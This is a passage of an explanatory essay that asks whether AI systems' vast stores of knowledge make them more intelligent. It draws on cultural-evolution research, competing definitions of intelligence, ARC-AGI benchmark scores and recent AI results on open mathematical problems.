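Some researchers who stress the importance of culture draw a very different conclusion about AI from Hinton's. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that it is wrong to think of large models as intelligent agents. Language models let people use what others have learned, as writing, print and libraries do, but on a larger scale. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

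They also compare models to markets. A price condenses the knowledge of many buyers and sellers into a number anyone can use, but nobody thinks the price is intelligent. Similarly, a model condenses a vast amount of writing into something people can search, summarise and recombine.

They argue that cultural progress needs both imitation, which spreads ideas, and innovation, which produces new ones. Innovation, in their view, depends on agents that can act on a changing world, form a picture of it, revise that picture when the evidence contradicts it and choose new goals. They say large models only imitate, and that making them bigger won't change that. They accept that a different kind of artificial system might one day both imitate and innovate. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 follow-up by two of the four, calls it a "category error" to see large models as agents in the making.

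If they are right, human history supports only half of Hinton's case. Accumulated knowledge did bring power, but to the people who used the books. A better library would make its readers more capable without overtaking them.

The comparison describes well how a language model gets most of its knowledge. It is less convincing as proof that a model can't be an agent, since a schoolteacher passes on culture and is also an intelligent agent. Developers now also train language models on the results of the models' own attempts at programming and mathematics, so the models learn some of what they know by finding out what works. And the agents that Qin and colleagues tested planned and ran machine-learning experiments.

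A better argument for this position is that most released models have frozen weights. Farrell and colleagues describe an agent as something that keeps revising its picture of the world, which these models can do only while the evidence stays in their input or notes.

### Finding a new use for a plant pot

Two years earlier, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, had tested the idea that models imitate but don't innovate. Participants were given everyday problems in which the usual tool was missing, such as holding a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. They could choose a coffee lid, which people associate with the sleeve but wouldn't help; a plant pot, which would protect their hands; or an irrelevant succulent. In a separate task, they chose the object that went best with the sleeve.

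| Participants | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 42 children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| 30 adults | 85% | 96% |

The researchers asked five language models the same questions, including GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. The models were almost as good as people at saying what went together, but much worse at solving the problems. They tended to choose the coffee lid again.

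Yiu and colleagues also describe experiments with a machine that lights up when someone puts the right block, or combination of blocks, on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by playing with the machine. Language models struggled to infer it from verbal descriptions of what the children had observed. The comparison was slightly unfair to the models, since only the children could choose what to try next.

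Both results come from models that date from early 2023 or before, and later models are much better at working out a rule from a few examples. Nobody appears to have published the plant-pot test with current models. A fair repeat would need new objects, because the original questions have been on the web for years and the answers may be in a model's training data. Until someone does this, the experiment is evidence only about the five models it tested.

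### What carries over to machines

The wheel experiments show that improvement can happen without understanding, given a supply of different attempts, a way to tell which are better and a way to keep the good ones. None of this depends on being human. A computer could simulate all 20,736 wheels in moments and pick the fastest without a theory or a predecessor to learn from. Ways of preparing manioc are harder to test, because the harm from a bad one takes years to appear.

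In Henrich's model, people lose skills because they copy imperfectly. Machines can copy weights perfectly, so α is zero, and a small number of machines could keep a skill that people on a small island would lose. But perfect copies don't vary, so β is also zero, and the formula gives no improvement however large N is. In people, imperfect copying also produces some of the improvements. Machines have to get their variety from somewhere else, such as different data, different tasks or deliberate experiments. One way, based on the hunter-gatherer camps, is to let groups of copies learn separately for a while before they exchange results.

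The toddlers' social skills matter less for machines. People need to follow a gaze or guess what a teacher means because they can't see one another's thoughts directly. Even people may not need teaching. In a basket-making experiment, *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* found that teaching was useful but that designs could improve without it. Language models have also skipped the slow beginning of human culture, since they start with much of what people have written.

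Language models still depend on people to decide which of their new ideas are worth keeping. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) asks whether a model could "lock in" an innovation by recognising how it improves on earlier solutions and explaining this to others. A Go program can do the first of these, but in most other fields an engineer or an editor chooses what goes into the next model's training data.

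People's lead over chimpanzees is an imperfect guide to how far machines could get ahead of people. Chimpanzees can't read, so the growth of human knowledge didn't help them. People can read what a machine writes, and they can use a tool it has designed without understanding how it works, as most people already do with their phones. As machines' knowledge grew, people would therefore become more capable too, as long as the machines' owners let them use that knowledge and enough of it could be put into words or built into tools.

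## Is a faster or better-informed learner a more intelligent one?

Machines could come to know far more than people do without being more intelligent, if intelligence is something other than knowledge. Psychologists were already debating what intelligence is in 1921, when the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked a group of them to define it and explain how to measure it. S. S. Colvin, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, called it "equivalent to the capacity to learn". W. F. Dearborn's definition, quoted in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, was similar: "The capacity to learn or to profit by experience."

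Colvin noticed that the tests of his day mostly covered things people had already learned, such as word meanings and the rules of arithmetic. He thought this was fair as long as everyone had the same opportunity to learn them. If two children have had the same lessons and one has learned more, that child must be the better learner.

Edward Thorndike (1920) of Columbia University had made fun of this kind of definition a year earlier with an imagined conversation. Smith says that intelligence is the ability to learn, and someone asks, "To learn what?" Smith answers that he means anything, and a teacher then mentions a boy who was among the slowest he ever knew at Latin but not at everything. Thorndike's entry in *Intelligence and Its Measurement* defines intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". This definition doesn't depend on how someone became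 able to give good responses.

A chatbot that does well in a vocabulary test is intelligent by Thorndike's definition, at least with words. Its score is very weak evidence of intelligence by Colvin's reasoning, because the chatbot has read many thousands of times more than the people who take the same test.

Most later definitions of intelligence include learning, but few consist of learning alone. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes a statement signed by 52 experts that lists the ability to "learn quickly and learn from experience" alongside reasoning, planning and solving problems. Following Raymond Cattell, psychologists also distinguish between crystallised and fluid intelligence. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes crystallised intelligence as the knowledge and skills people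 have built up by solving earlier problems. Fluid intelligence is the ability to understand and solve unfamiliar problems efficiently. An experienced tax lawyer may have far more crystallised intelligence than her trainee, but the trainee may still be quicker to work out the rules of a new board game. Pooling what thousands of copies of a machine have learned increases crystallised intelligence, but it is much less clear whether it also increases fluid intelligence.

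### Do people with high test scores improve more?

If intelligence is the capacity to learn, people who do well in intelligence tests should improve more when they practise something. Herbert Woodrow, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, had good reason to expect this, because he defined intelligence as the "capacity to acquire capacity" (quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, a 2026 paper on definitions for AI).

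In *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement with Practice*, Woodrow (1938) had 56 people practise seven tasks for 39 days, including adding rows of numbers, unscrambling words, estimating lengths and drawing little gates as fast as they could. Practice helped a lot. The average number of words they could unscramble in ten minutes rose from 34 to 51.

Woodrow also gave them several intelligence tests and looked for factors that could explain why people who did well in one test tended to do well in another. A test's loading on a factor is like a correlation, so a loading near 1 means that the test measures little else and a loading near 0 means that it has almost nothing to do with the factor. The intelligence tests shared one factor, with loadings between 0.57 and 0.84. People's improvement at six of the seven tasks had loadings on this factor between −0.21 and 0.01, and Woodrow treated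 anything smaller than 0.26 as probably insignificant. Improvement at the seventh task, which involved crossing out certain vowels, had a loading of 0.35.

He didn't find a separate talent for improving either. The gains in five of the tasks each loaded most heavily on a different factor, so someone who got much better at adding might not get much better at estimating lengths. This supports asking, as Thorndike did, what the learner is learning.

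However, the tasks may have been a poor choice for testing Colvin's idea, since drawing gates quickly has little in common with learning algebra. People's starting scores in five of the seven tasks were also nearly unrelated to the intelligence factor, so we would expect their gains to be too. Woodrow warned that gains are hard to compare, since raising a score from 90 to 95 may take much more ability than raising it from 40 to 45. Gagné (1967), in *Learning and Individual Differences*, later wrote that psychologists could call what intelligence tests measure "learning ability" only "by arbitrary definition".

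### Do some students learn faster than others?

School subjects are a better test. In 2023 Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported an "astonishing regularity" in how fast students learn. Their data covered 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 learners in tutoring programs, online courses and educational games, in subjects from primary-school fractions to college physics. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) re-examines these data.

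A typical student got about 65% of answers right at the start and needed about seven practice attempts at a skill to reach 80%. Koedinger's team then calculated how many attempts students would need if they differed from the typical one only in what they knew at the start, or only in how fast they learned.

| What differs | Attempts needed by a student at the 25th percentile | Attempts needed by a student at the 75th percentile |
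|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | 13 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 8 | 7 |

The students therefore seemed to differ a lot in knowledge but hardly at all in learning speed. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found much the same in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, which covered over 15,000 students and six mathematics topics. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of more than 612,000 student interactions with an online chemistry course, found that students with weaker mathematics knew less at the start but learned at nearly the same rate.

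"Astonishing regularity" overstates the result a little. In Koedinger's data, the gap in learning rate between students at the 25th and 75th percentiles was about a fifth of the typical rate. Across the six topics Simpson and colleagues studied, it ranged from about 4% to 26%. A student who learns a fifth faster than another could be well ahead after ten years of school.

Skycak points out a more serious problem in *Critique of Paper*, which is that the measured rates cover only the practice attempts and leave out what students learned from the lesson beforehand. Suppose two students who know nothing about fractions hear the same explanation. The first understands nearly all of it and gets 80% of the first exercises right, while the second gets 50%. If both then improve at the same rate, the analysis records equal learning rates and unequal starting knowledge, although the first student learned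 much more from the lesson.

Lee and colleagues found that the result also depends on how much of each student's practice the analysis includes. When they used only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in starting knowledge barely changed, but the estimated spread in learning rates rose by 118% in the median dataset.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Anna's accuracy rises from 60% to 80% over ten attempts, while Ben's rises from 60% to 70%, so Anna learns twice as fast. By the hundredth attempt, when there is little left to learn, Anna is at 85% and Ben at 82%. Over all hundred attempts, she gained an average of 0.25 percentage points per attempt and he gained 0.22, which makes them look almost equally fast. Tutoring programs also tend to move students on once they have mastered a skill, so the longest records often come from struggling students. Lee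 and colleagues don't claim to know which of several such causes matters most.

The students were also learning under good conditions, answering questions and getting immediate feedback, as one of Koedinger's co-authors explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*. People's learning speeds may differ more when they have to learn from a dull lecture or from everyday experience.

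The finding that students differ greatly in what they know when they start practising still holds. A test of knowledge partly measures their earlier opportunities, so the best-informed student isn't necessarily the best learner. Even after Lee's correction, students' learning rates differ very little compared with the gap between children and language models, which typically need at least a thousand times as many words as children do.

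### Performance in every possible environment

Definitions based on human tests are awkward for machines, so some computer scientists have tried to define intelligence mathematically. The best-known attempt is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they measure how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

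intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

An environment is anything a computer could simulate that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a market. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum runs over all such environments.

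An agent can earn rewards by already knowing what to do or by learning it quickly, and both raise its score. Faster hardware alone doesn't raise it, because the formula doesn't include how long the agent thinks between actions.

Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this score is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a program can get closer and closer to the exact score but never finish calculating it. The weights are also partly a matter of choice, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language.

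Giving simple environments extra weight is also controversial. Legg and Hutter justify it with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their emphasis on good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection is reasonable when data are missing. If two explanations of a patient's symptoms fit all the test results, a doctor who treats only the simpler one may make a dangerous mistake.

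### Skill compared with preparation

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues against measuring intelligence by skill. He says developers can produce almost any level of skill if they give a system unlimited knowledge or practice. A chess program that plays brilliantly after billions of games may be unable to learn draughts. Chollet calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence" and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it started with and what it has experienced into new skills.

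His full formula uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of programs. Simplified, it is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty here means how far a task goes beyond what the learner has practised. If a child and a program reach the same level of skill but the program needed a thousand times as much relevant preparation, the program scores far lower. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the measure as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them.

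Two invented programs show how the choice of formula can reverse a ranking. Library stores records of 890 rounds each of games A and B but has never encountered game C. Starter has no records but learns quickly. Both then play ten rounds of each game. In each game, Starter loses the first four rounds, works out how to win, and wins the other six. In this example, the shortest programs for games A, B and C are one, two and three bits long, far shorter than real ones would be.

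| Game | Weight | Library's wins | Starter's wins | Games in Library's experience | Games in Starter's experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 900 | 10 |
| B | 1/4 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 900 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 | 10 |

On Legg and Hutter's measure, Library scores ½ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.9 + ⅛ × 0.2 = 0.70. Starter scores 0.525, so Library is more intelligent.

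If all three games are equally difficult, we can apply Chollet's measure by dividing each program's wins by the number of games in its experience. Library gets 9/900 = 0.01 for each of the games it knows and 2/10 = 0.2 for game C, an average of 0.07. Starter gets 0.6 for every game, which makes it about eight times as intelligent as Library by this measure.

Even Legg and Hutter's ranking depends on how complex each game is. If C were the simplest game and B the most complex, Library's score would fall to 0.44, below Starter's, which would stay at 0.525. A knowledgeable agent does well on this measure only if it knows about the environments that carry the most weight.

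The same example shows what happens to Hinton's argument. Suppose that a thousand copies of Starter each play ten rounds of every game and merge what they learn, and that the merged program then wins every round. Its score on Legg and Hutter's measure rises from 0.525 to 0.875, the maximum for these three games. On the simplified version of Chollet's measure it falls from 0.6 to 0.001, because the merged program has the experience of all thousand copies. (Chollet's real formula counts only information that is relevant and new to the learner, so the fall would be less steep. But the extra experience would still count against the program.)

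Hinton's inference from more knowledge to more intelligence holds up fairly well if intelligence means performance, but fails if it means efficiency. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which definition is right. *On the universal definition of intelligence* favours learning efficiency and notes that people call children gifted because they learn fast, not because they know a lot. But most patients would rather have a surgeon who has done an operation 5,000 times than a brilliant student who has watched it twice, and few people would say that the surgeon's experience made her less intelligent. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

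Performance matters more than efficiency for predicting what machines will be able to do, since a machine that can design a better battery is just as useful even if it needed a million times more data than an engineer. Efficiency matters when conditions change and nobody has data about the new conditions.

### Measuring knowledge and learning separately

Researchers can score abilities separately instead of combining them into one number. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence that treats general knowledge, speed and the storage of new memories as separate abilities. A model with frozen weights can do very well on general knowledge but badly on storing new memories, and a single total would not show this difference.

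Chollet designed a test on which stored knowledge is of little use. In the first two versions of his ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver sees two to six pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows a grid before and after a hidden rule changes it, such as every shape sliding right until it meets a wall. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to Case and Danger, no two puzzles share a rule, and the rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

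ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out by trying things. Humans can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported a best score of 0.50% for the leading AI models at the start. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

At first sight, this looks like a huge improvement in learning from little experience. The games that count towards these scores aren't public, so a model can't simply have memorised the solutions. To do well, it has to work out at least some of the rules during play.

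But the percentages measure only skill, the top half of Chollet's fraction. To calculate the bottom half, researchers would need to know how much relevant material each model was trained on, which companies don't publish. Once a type of test is known, developers can generate thousands of similar games and train models on them. A model trained this way may need only a few moves to recognise the kind of game, while a person new to such games has to work out much more. Colvin's condition that everybody should have had the same opportunity to learn doesn't hold here.

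There is some evidence that preparation matters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the first ARC-AGI test but 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 when that test came out. If the first score had reflected a general ability to learn new rules, the second should have been higher. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 also require exploration and planning, which the grid puzzles in the first test don't, so a lack of practice with the rules may not be the only explanation.

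A model's score also depends on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games. That score is the fairest one for comparing companies. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with another harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's input. The model was the same, so the extra 37 points came from better handling of what it had seen and done so far. Someone who takes an exam with a well-organised notebook has a similar advantage, and it is debatable whether the notebook counts as part of the person's intelligence.

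The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% therefore probably reflects both better learning and more preparation, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed. A better test would use a type of task that developers had never seen. The first scores on each new version of ARC-AGI come closest to this, so the 0.50% from March is better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar problems than the September score, though only for the models of that time. Case and Danger expect a fourth version to test open-ended innovation. If models trained before its release do well on it straight away, preparation will be a much less convincing explanation.

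*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions of intelligence based on performance can be so loose that existing systems easily satisfy them. It also warns that definitions based on acquiring skills can become so tied to one type of puzzle that the test measures talent for that puzzle instead of general intelligence.

### Solving puzzles with almost no knowledge

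Case and Danger took the opposite approach to ARC-AGI with AlexNot, a program that has no neural network and wasn't trained on internet text. For each puzzle, AlexNot searches for a short program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. It keeps the more promising candidates, changes them slightly and tests the new versions. The search favours short programs because a rule such as "move every shape to the right" is more likely to work on a new grid than a long list of which squares changed colour.

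AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of computing for each, costing $0.000035. Case and Danger say this is comparable to the top three scores in the 2025 contest and over 5,000 times cheaper. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the contest scores came from private puzzles, while anyone building a program can study the public ones. AlexNot and the neural network that won the 2025 contest together scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

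AlexNot's score of 13% is far below what people score, and it can't answer a question about history or write a letter. It would do much worse than a leading language model on average across a wide range of environments. But it solves some unfamiliar problems with almost no prior knowledge, so extensive knowledge isn't necessary for every kind of reasoning that intelligence tests measure.

Using little computing time doesn't show that AlexNot is a very efficient learner in Chollet's sense, because his measure concerns information. AlexNot also started with prior knowledge, in the form of pattern-matchers that Case and Danger wrote to guide its search using basic ideas about the grids. Its programmers therefore deserve some of the credit for its score, just as the people who wrote a language model's training text deserve some of the credit for the model's score.

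## Can a large store of knowledge produce new insight?

New ideas often join two things that different people already knew. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found one of these connections by reading medical journals. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and blood vessels less likely to constrict. Others reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have viscous blood and vessels that constrict too easily. The two groups of papers didn't cite each other, but Swanson combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

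*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial of the treatment in 32 patients. Some took 12 capsules of fish oil a day and the rest took olive oil, without knowing which they had. The fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's alone, but not in those who also had another disease.

Swanson called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge". His suggestion was an insight, meaning a new and correct idea that doesn't just restate what the learner has read or heard. Yet every fact behind it was already in print, and finding it only required a reader who knew both groups of papers. A large language model has been trained on both, along with thousands of others that few people have read together.

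As knowledge grows, people find it harder to read across fields. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, calls this the burden of knowledge. In a 2009 study, he found that American inventors were getting their first patents later in life, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. A heart specialist who needs fifteen years to master her field has little time for journals about nutrition. She could work with a nutritionist, but first she would have to suspect that nutrition mattered. A model doesn't have to choose a specialty, so it may escape this limit. *Analogical Reasoning and Creativity* argues that most new insights come from carrying concepts from one field to another or from generalising old ones. If so, a model's breadth should be a great advantage.

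### Hinton's compression argument

Hinton thinks that training forces models to find such links, because a model has too few connections to store everything separately and so has to store what different things have in common. He often describes asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales. Warmth makes the microbes in a heap work faster, which produces more warmth, and neutrons in a bomb split atoms, which release more neutrons.

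Suppose a program has to store 100 temperatures from a compost heap and 100 neutron counts from a bomb, at 10 bits each. Storing every number takes 2,000 bits. But in both lists, each number is the previous one times a fixed multiplier. Suppose this rule takes 100 bits to write down, and each list needs another 20 bits for its first number and its multiplier. If each list has its own copy of the rule, the two lists take 240 bits in total. If they share one copy, they take 140. So the smallest file describes the heap and the bomb as two cases of the same rule, although nobody told the program that they were alike.

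Today's models seem to be short of storage capacity. The higher of the two main estimates of how much models can memorise is 3.6 bits per weight, so a model with 5 trillion weights could hold 18 trillion bits. In the Chinchilla formula, the error that no amount of training removes is about 2.4 bits per token. At that rate, 100 trillion tokens of text contain about 240 trillion bits that a model could learn only by memorising, about thirteen times as much as it could hold.

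The compost heap example is weak evidence, though, because Hinton thought of the comparison and the model only had to explain it. The model may also have read similar comparisons, since textbooks often describe chain reactions by analogy.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that models remember so much that it may get in the way of thinking, while people are bad at memorising and so have to look for general patterns. He would like to remove most of a model's knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and look up facts as needed.

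Hinton and Karpathy agree that limited capacity encourages understanding, but they disagree about whether models' capacity is limited enough. The calculation above supports Hinton's view for text as a whole. But a model can still memorise whatever it sees often enough, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did with facts that appeared a thousand times. Textbook examples and famous arguments appear that often, so a model may remember how an expert solved a problem without learning the general method.

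### Two facts in the same memory

In 2023 Patel asked why models that had memorised so much human writing hadn't made a single connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person with that much knowledge would notice when two findings together pointed to a cure. In the 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern calls the lack of such discoveries "a genuine puzzle", since tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously by then.

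Part of the answer may be that a model can store two facts without being able to use them together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, trained models on invented facts, such as who somebody's spouse is and, separately, where that spouse was born. When the models had to say immediately where the person's spouse was born, they did no better than guessing. They did much better when they could first write down the spouse's name. If the same is true of facts about fish oil and Raynaud's, a model can connect them only when something prompts it to reason about both together, which normally happens only when somebody asks.

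Gwern contrasts chatbots with human researchers, who keep thinking when nobody has asked them anything and may get good ideas in the shower or during a dream. A chatbot does nothing between questions. Gwern also compares its frozen weights to a form of amnesia, and knows of nobody with that condition who produced a major new idea.

His remedy is a loop that runs in the background:

1. A program picks two stored facts or concepts at random.
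2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best results to its store, where later rounds can combine them with something else.

Most pairs would produce nothing useful, so this would be expensive. Gwern's rough upper limit is 20 times as much computing for daydreams as for ordinary work, and few customers would pay for that. Companies might instead run a few expensive models this way and train cheaper ones on the ideas they produce.

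Gwern cites a model of innovation by the economist Charles I. Jones (2021) to show that the supply of ideas needn't run out. In a simplified version, every combination of known ingredients has a random value, and each extra point of value makes a combination about 2.7 times rarer. The best of N combinations is then worth about 0.577 + ln N.

| Known ingredients | Value of the best single ingredient | Best pair | Best combination of any size |
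|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 69.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 13.7 | 694 |

In the last column, ten times as much knowledge allows an idea about ten times as good, but only if every combination is tested. Even 100 ingredients have more combinations than any computer could ever test. A program that can test only a billion will find a best value of about 21, whether it has 100 ingredients or a million. Making it a thousand times faster adds only 7 points. To gain more from its knowledge, it has to predict which combinations are worth testing.

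It also has to recognise a good idea. Suppose one pair in a million is valuable, and the second model always approves it but also approves one in a hundred of the worthless pairs. Out of a million pairs, it will approve one valuable pair and about 10,000 worthless ones, and somebody has to test them all. The loop should therefore work best where checking is easy and reliable, as it is for many mathematical proofs.

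### Good students and new questions

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that more knowledge is what models need. He writes that he was an excellent student but a mediocre researcher. He could predict what examiners would ask but couldn't invent an idea that wasn't in a book. He argues that great scientists ask questions nobody else has asked and doubt what they were taught, so they aren't just better versions of good students. In his view, the models of the time were only filling gaps between things people already knew.

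Wolf cites Copernicus, who proposed that the earth goes round the sun "despite all his training dataset". But the Greek astronomer Aristarchus had proposed this about 1,800 years earlier, and Copernicus knew of him. Wolf's example of CRISPR is even closer to what Swanson did. Biologists already knew CRISPR as a bacterial defence against viruses when Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. In both cases, existing knowledge supplied part of the new idea. The hard part was seeing which neglected idea deserved another look, or what other use a familiar mechanism had.

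Wolf anticipated the objection that AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised every expert. He calls the move an excellent answer to a question that the rules of Go had already defined. He thinks inventing a game like Go would be a greater achievement (Fortune, 2025). He also expected that a model would soon find a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said that this wouldn't be a revolution either. So a model that solves famous problems doesn't refute him. He says it would count as a revolution if a model connected two unrelated areas of mathematics and so proposed a new one.

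Wolf suggests testing for this kind of ability by giving a model the background to a discovery too recent to be in its training data and seeing whether it starts to produce the right questions. Hassabis has proposed a historical version, which would test whether a model trained on nothing later than 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Too little old text survives to train a model as capable as today's. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained a model with 4 billion weights on about 80 billion tokens of text from 1913 or earlier, mainly to study how people thought at the time. A leading model may be trained on more than a thousand times as much text. If the smaller model failed to discover relativity, nobody could tell whether it lacked insight or had too little training text. If it succeeded, critics would check whether the questions contained hints or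 the scanned books contained modern footnotes.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Unsolved problems make a cleaner test because a model can use everything people know, but the answer can't be in its training data, provided the problem really is open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of Erdős's problems, had missed. Finding them was useful, but the insights came from the people who wrote the papers.

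Models then improved quickly. In February 2026, mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, made up of ten research questions whose answers they had found but not published. OpenAI claimed to have solved six, according to a research roundup by Anthropic (2026). Later an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

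The research organisation Epoch AI built a stricter test with Bloom. He picked the 68 problems he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open on his site in August 2026. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of that standard. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how five models each tried every problem once, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. They had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

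| Who tried the 68 problems | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, one attempt each per problem | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt per problem | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, including extra attempts with larger budgets | 5 |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 |

One of Astra's five solutions disproved a conjecture by Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős thought that the largest number in such a set of n numbers was always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n.

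All five models were trained on an enormous amount of text, and Epoch also gave them an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but four of them solved nothing. Astra may have more knowledge than the others, but a library of that size should have narrowed the difference, so Astra was probably better at using its knowledge. Even Astra failed most of the time. It produced five solutions at a total computing cost of over $220,000, nearly all of which went to failed attempts.

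Requiring Lean also makes the test harder for the models. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked and that had to be derived from scratch. The proof's need for that theorem is also a good argument against Karpathy's idea of removing most of a model's knowledge, because a model could look the theorem up only if it had some idea that such a theorem existed and might help.

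### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Many of the 17 solutions came from OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, most of them produced by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant.

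OpenAI therefore published results on about 9% of the problems it tried. This isn't a success rate, because the company left out some results, and some of the published ones may be wrong. Bloom's list is a better guide because he chose it before the release, so OpenAI couldn't have limited it to problems its model could solve. AI had solved at most a quarter of the problems on the list by the end of October, which is far more than Astra managed in September.

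Mathematicians will need a long time to check the manuscripts. About 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One had a wrong sign in an argument on which the other two depended, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

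A Lean proof removes most of the doubt about the logic, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's best-known result shows why. In September it announced that 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, directed by its mathematicians, had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, by showing that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, so the model may have produced two different proofs.

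Like most mathematicians' work, the Navier–Stokes result also depended on earlier human ideas. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach that the model used. Two other mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their unpublished ideas, which the company denies. If they are right, the copies had a strong hint about which approach would work; if not, the copies found a way to finish what several experts had been trying to do.

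These results largely answer Patel's question for mathematics. Models with a lot of knowledge now find things that nobody knew, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they are only a new kind of library. The results don't show that knowledge alone was responsible, because developers also trained these models to reason and gave them a great deal of computing time for each problem.

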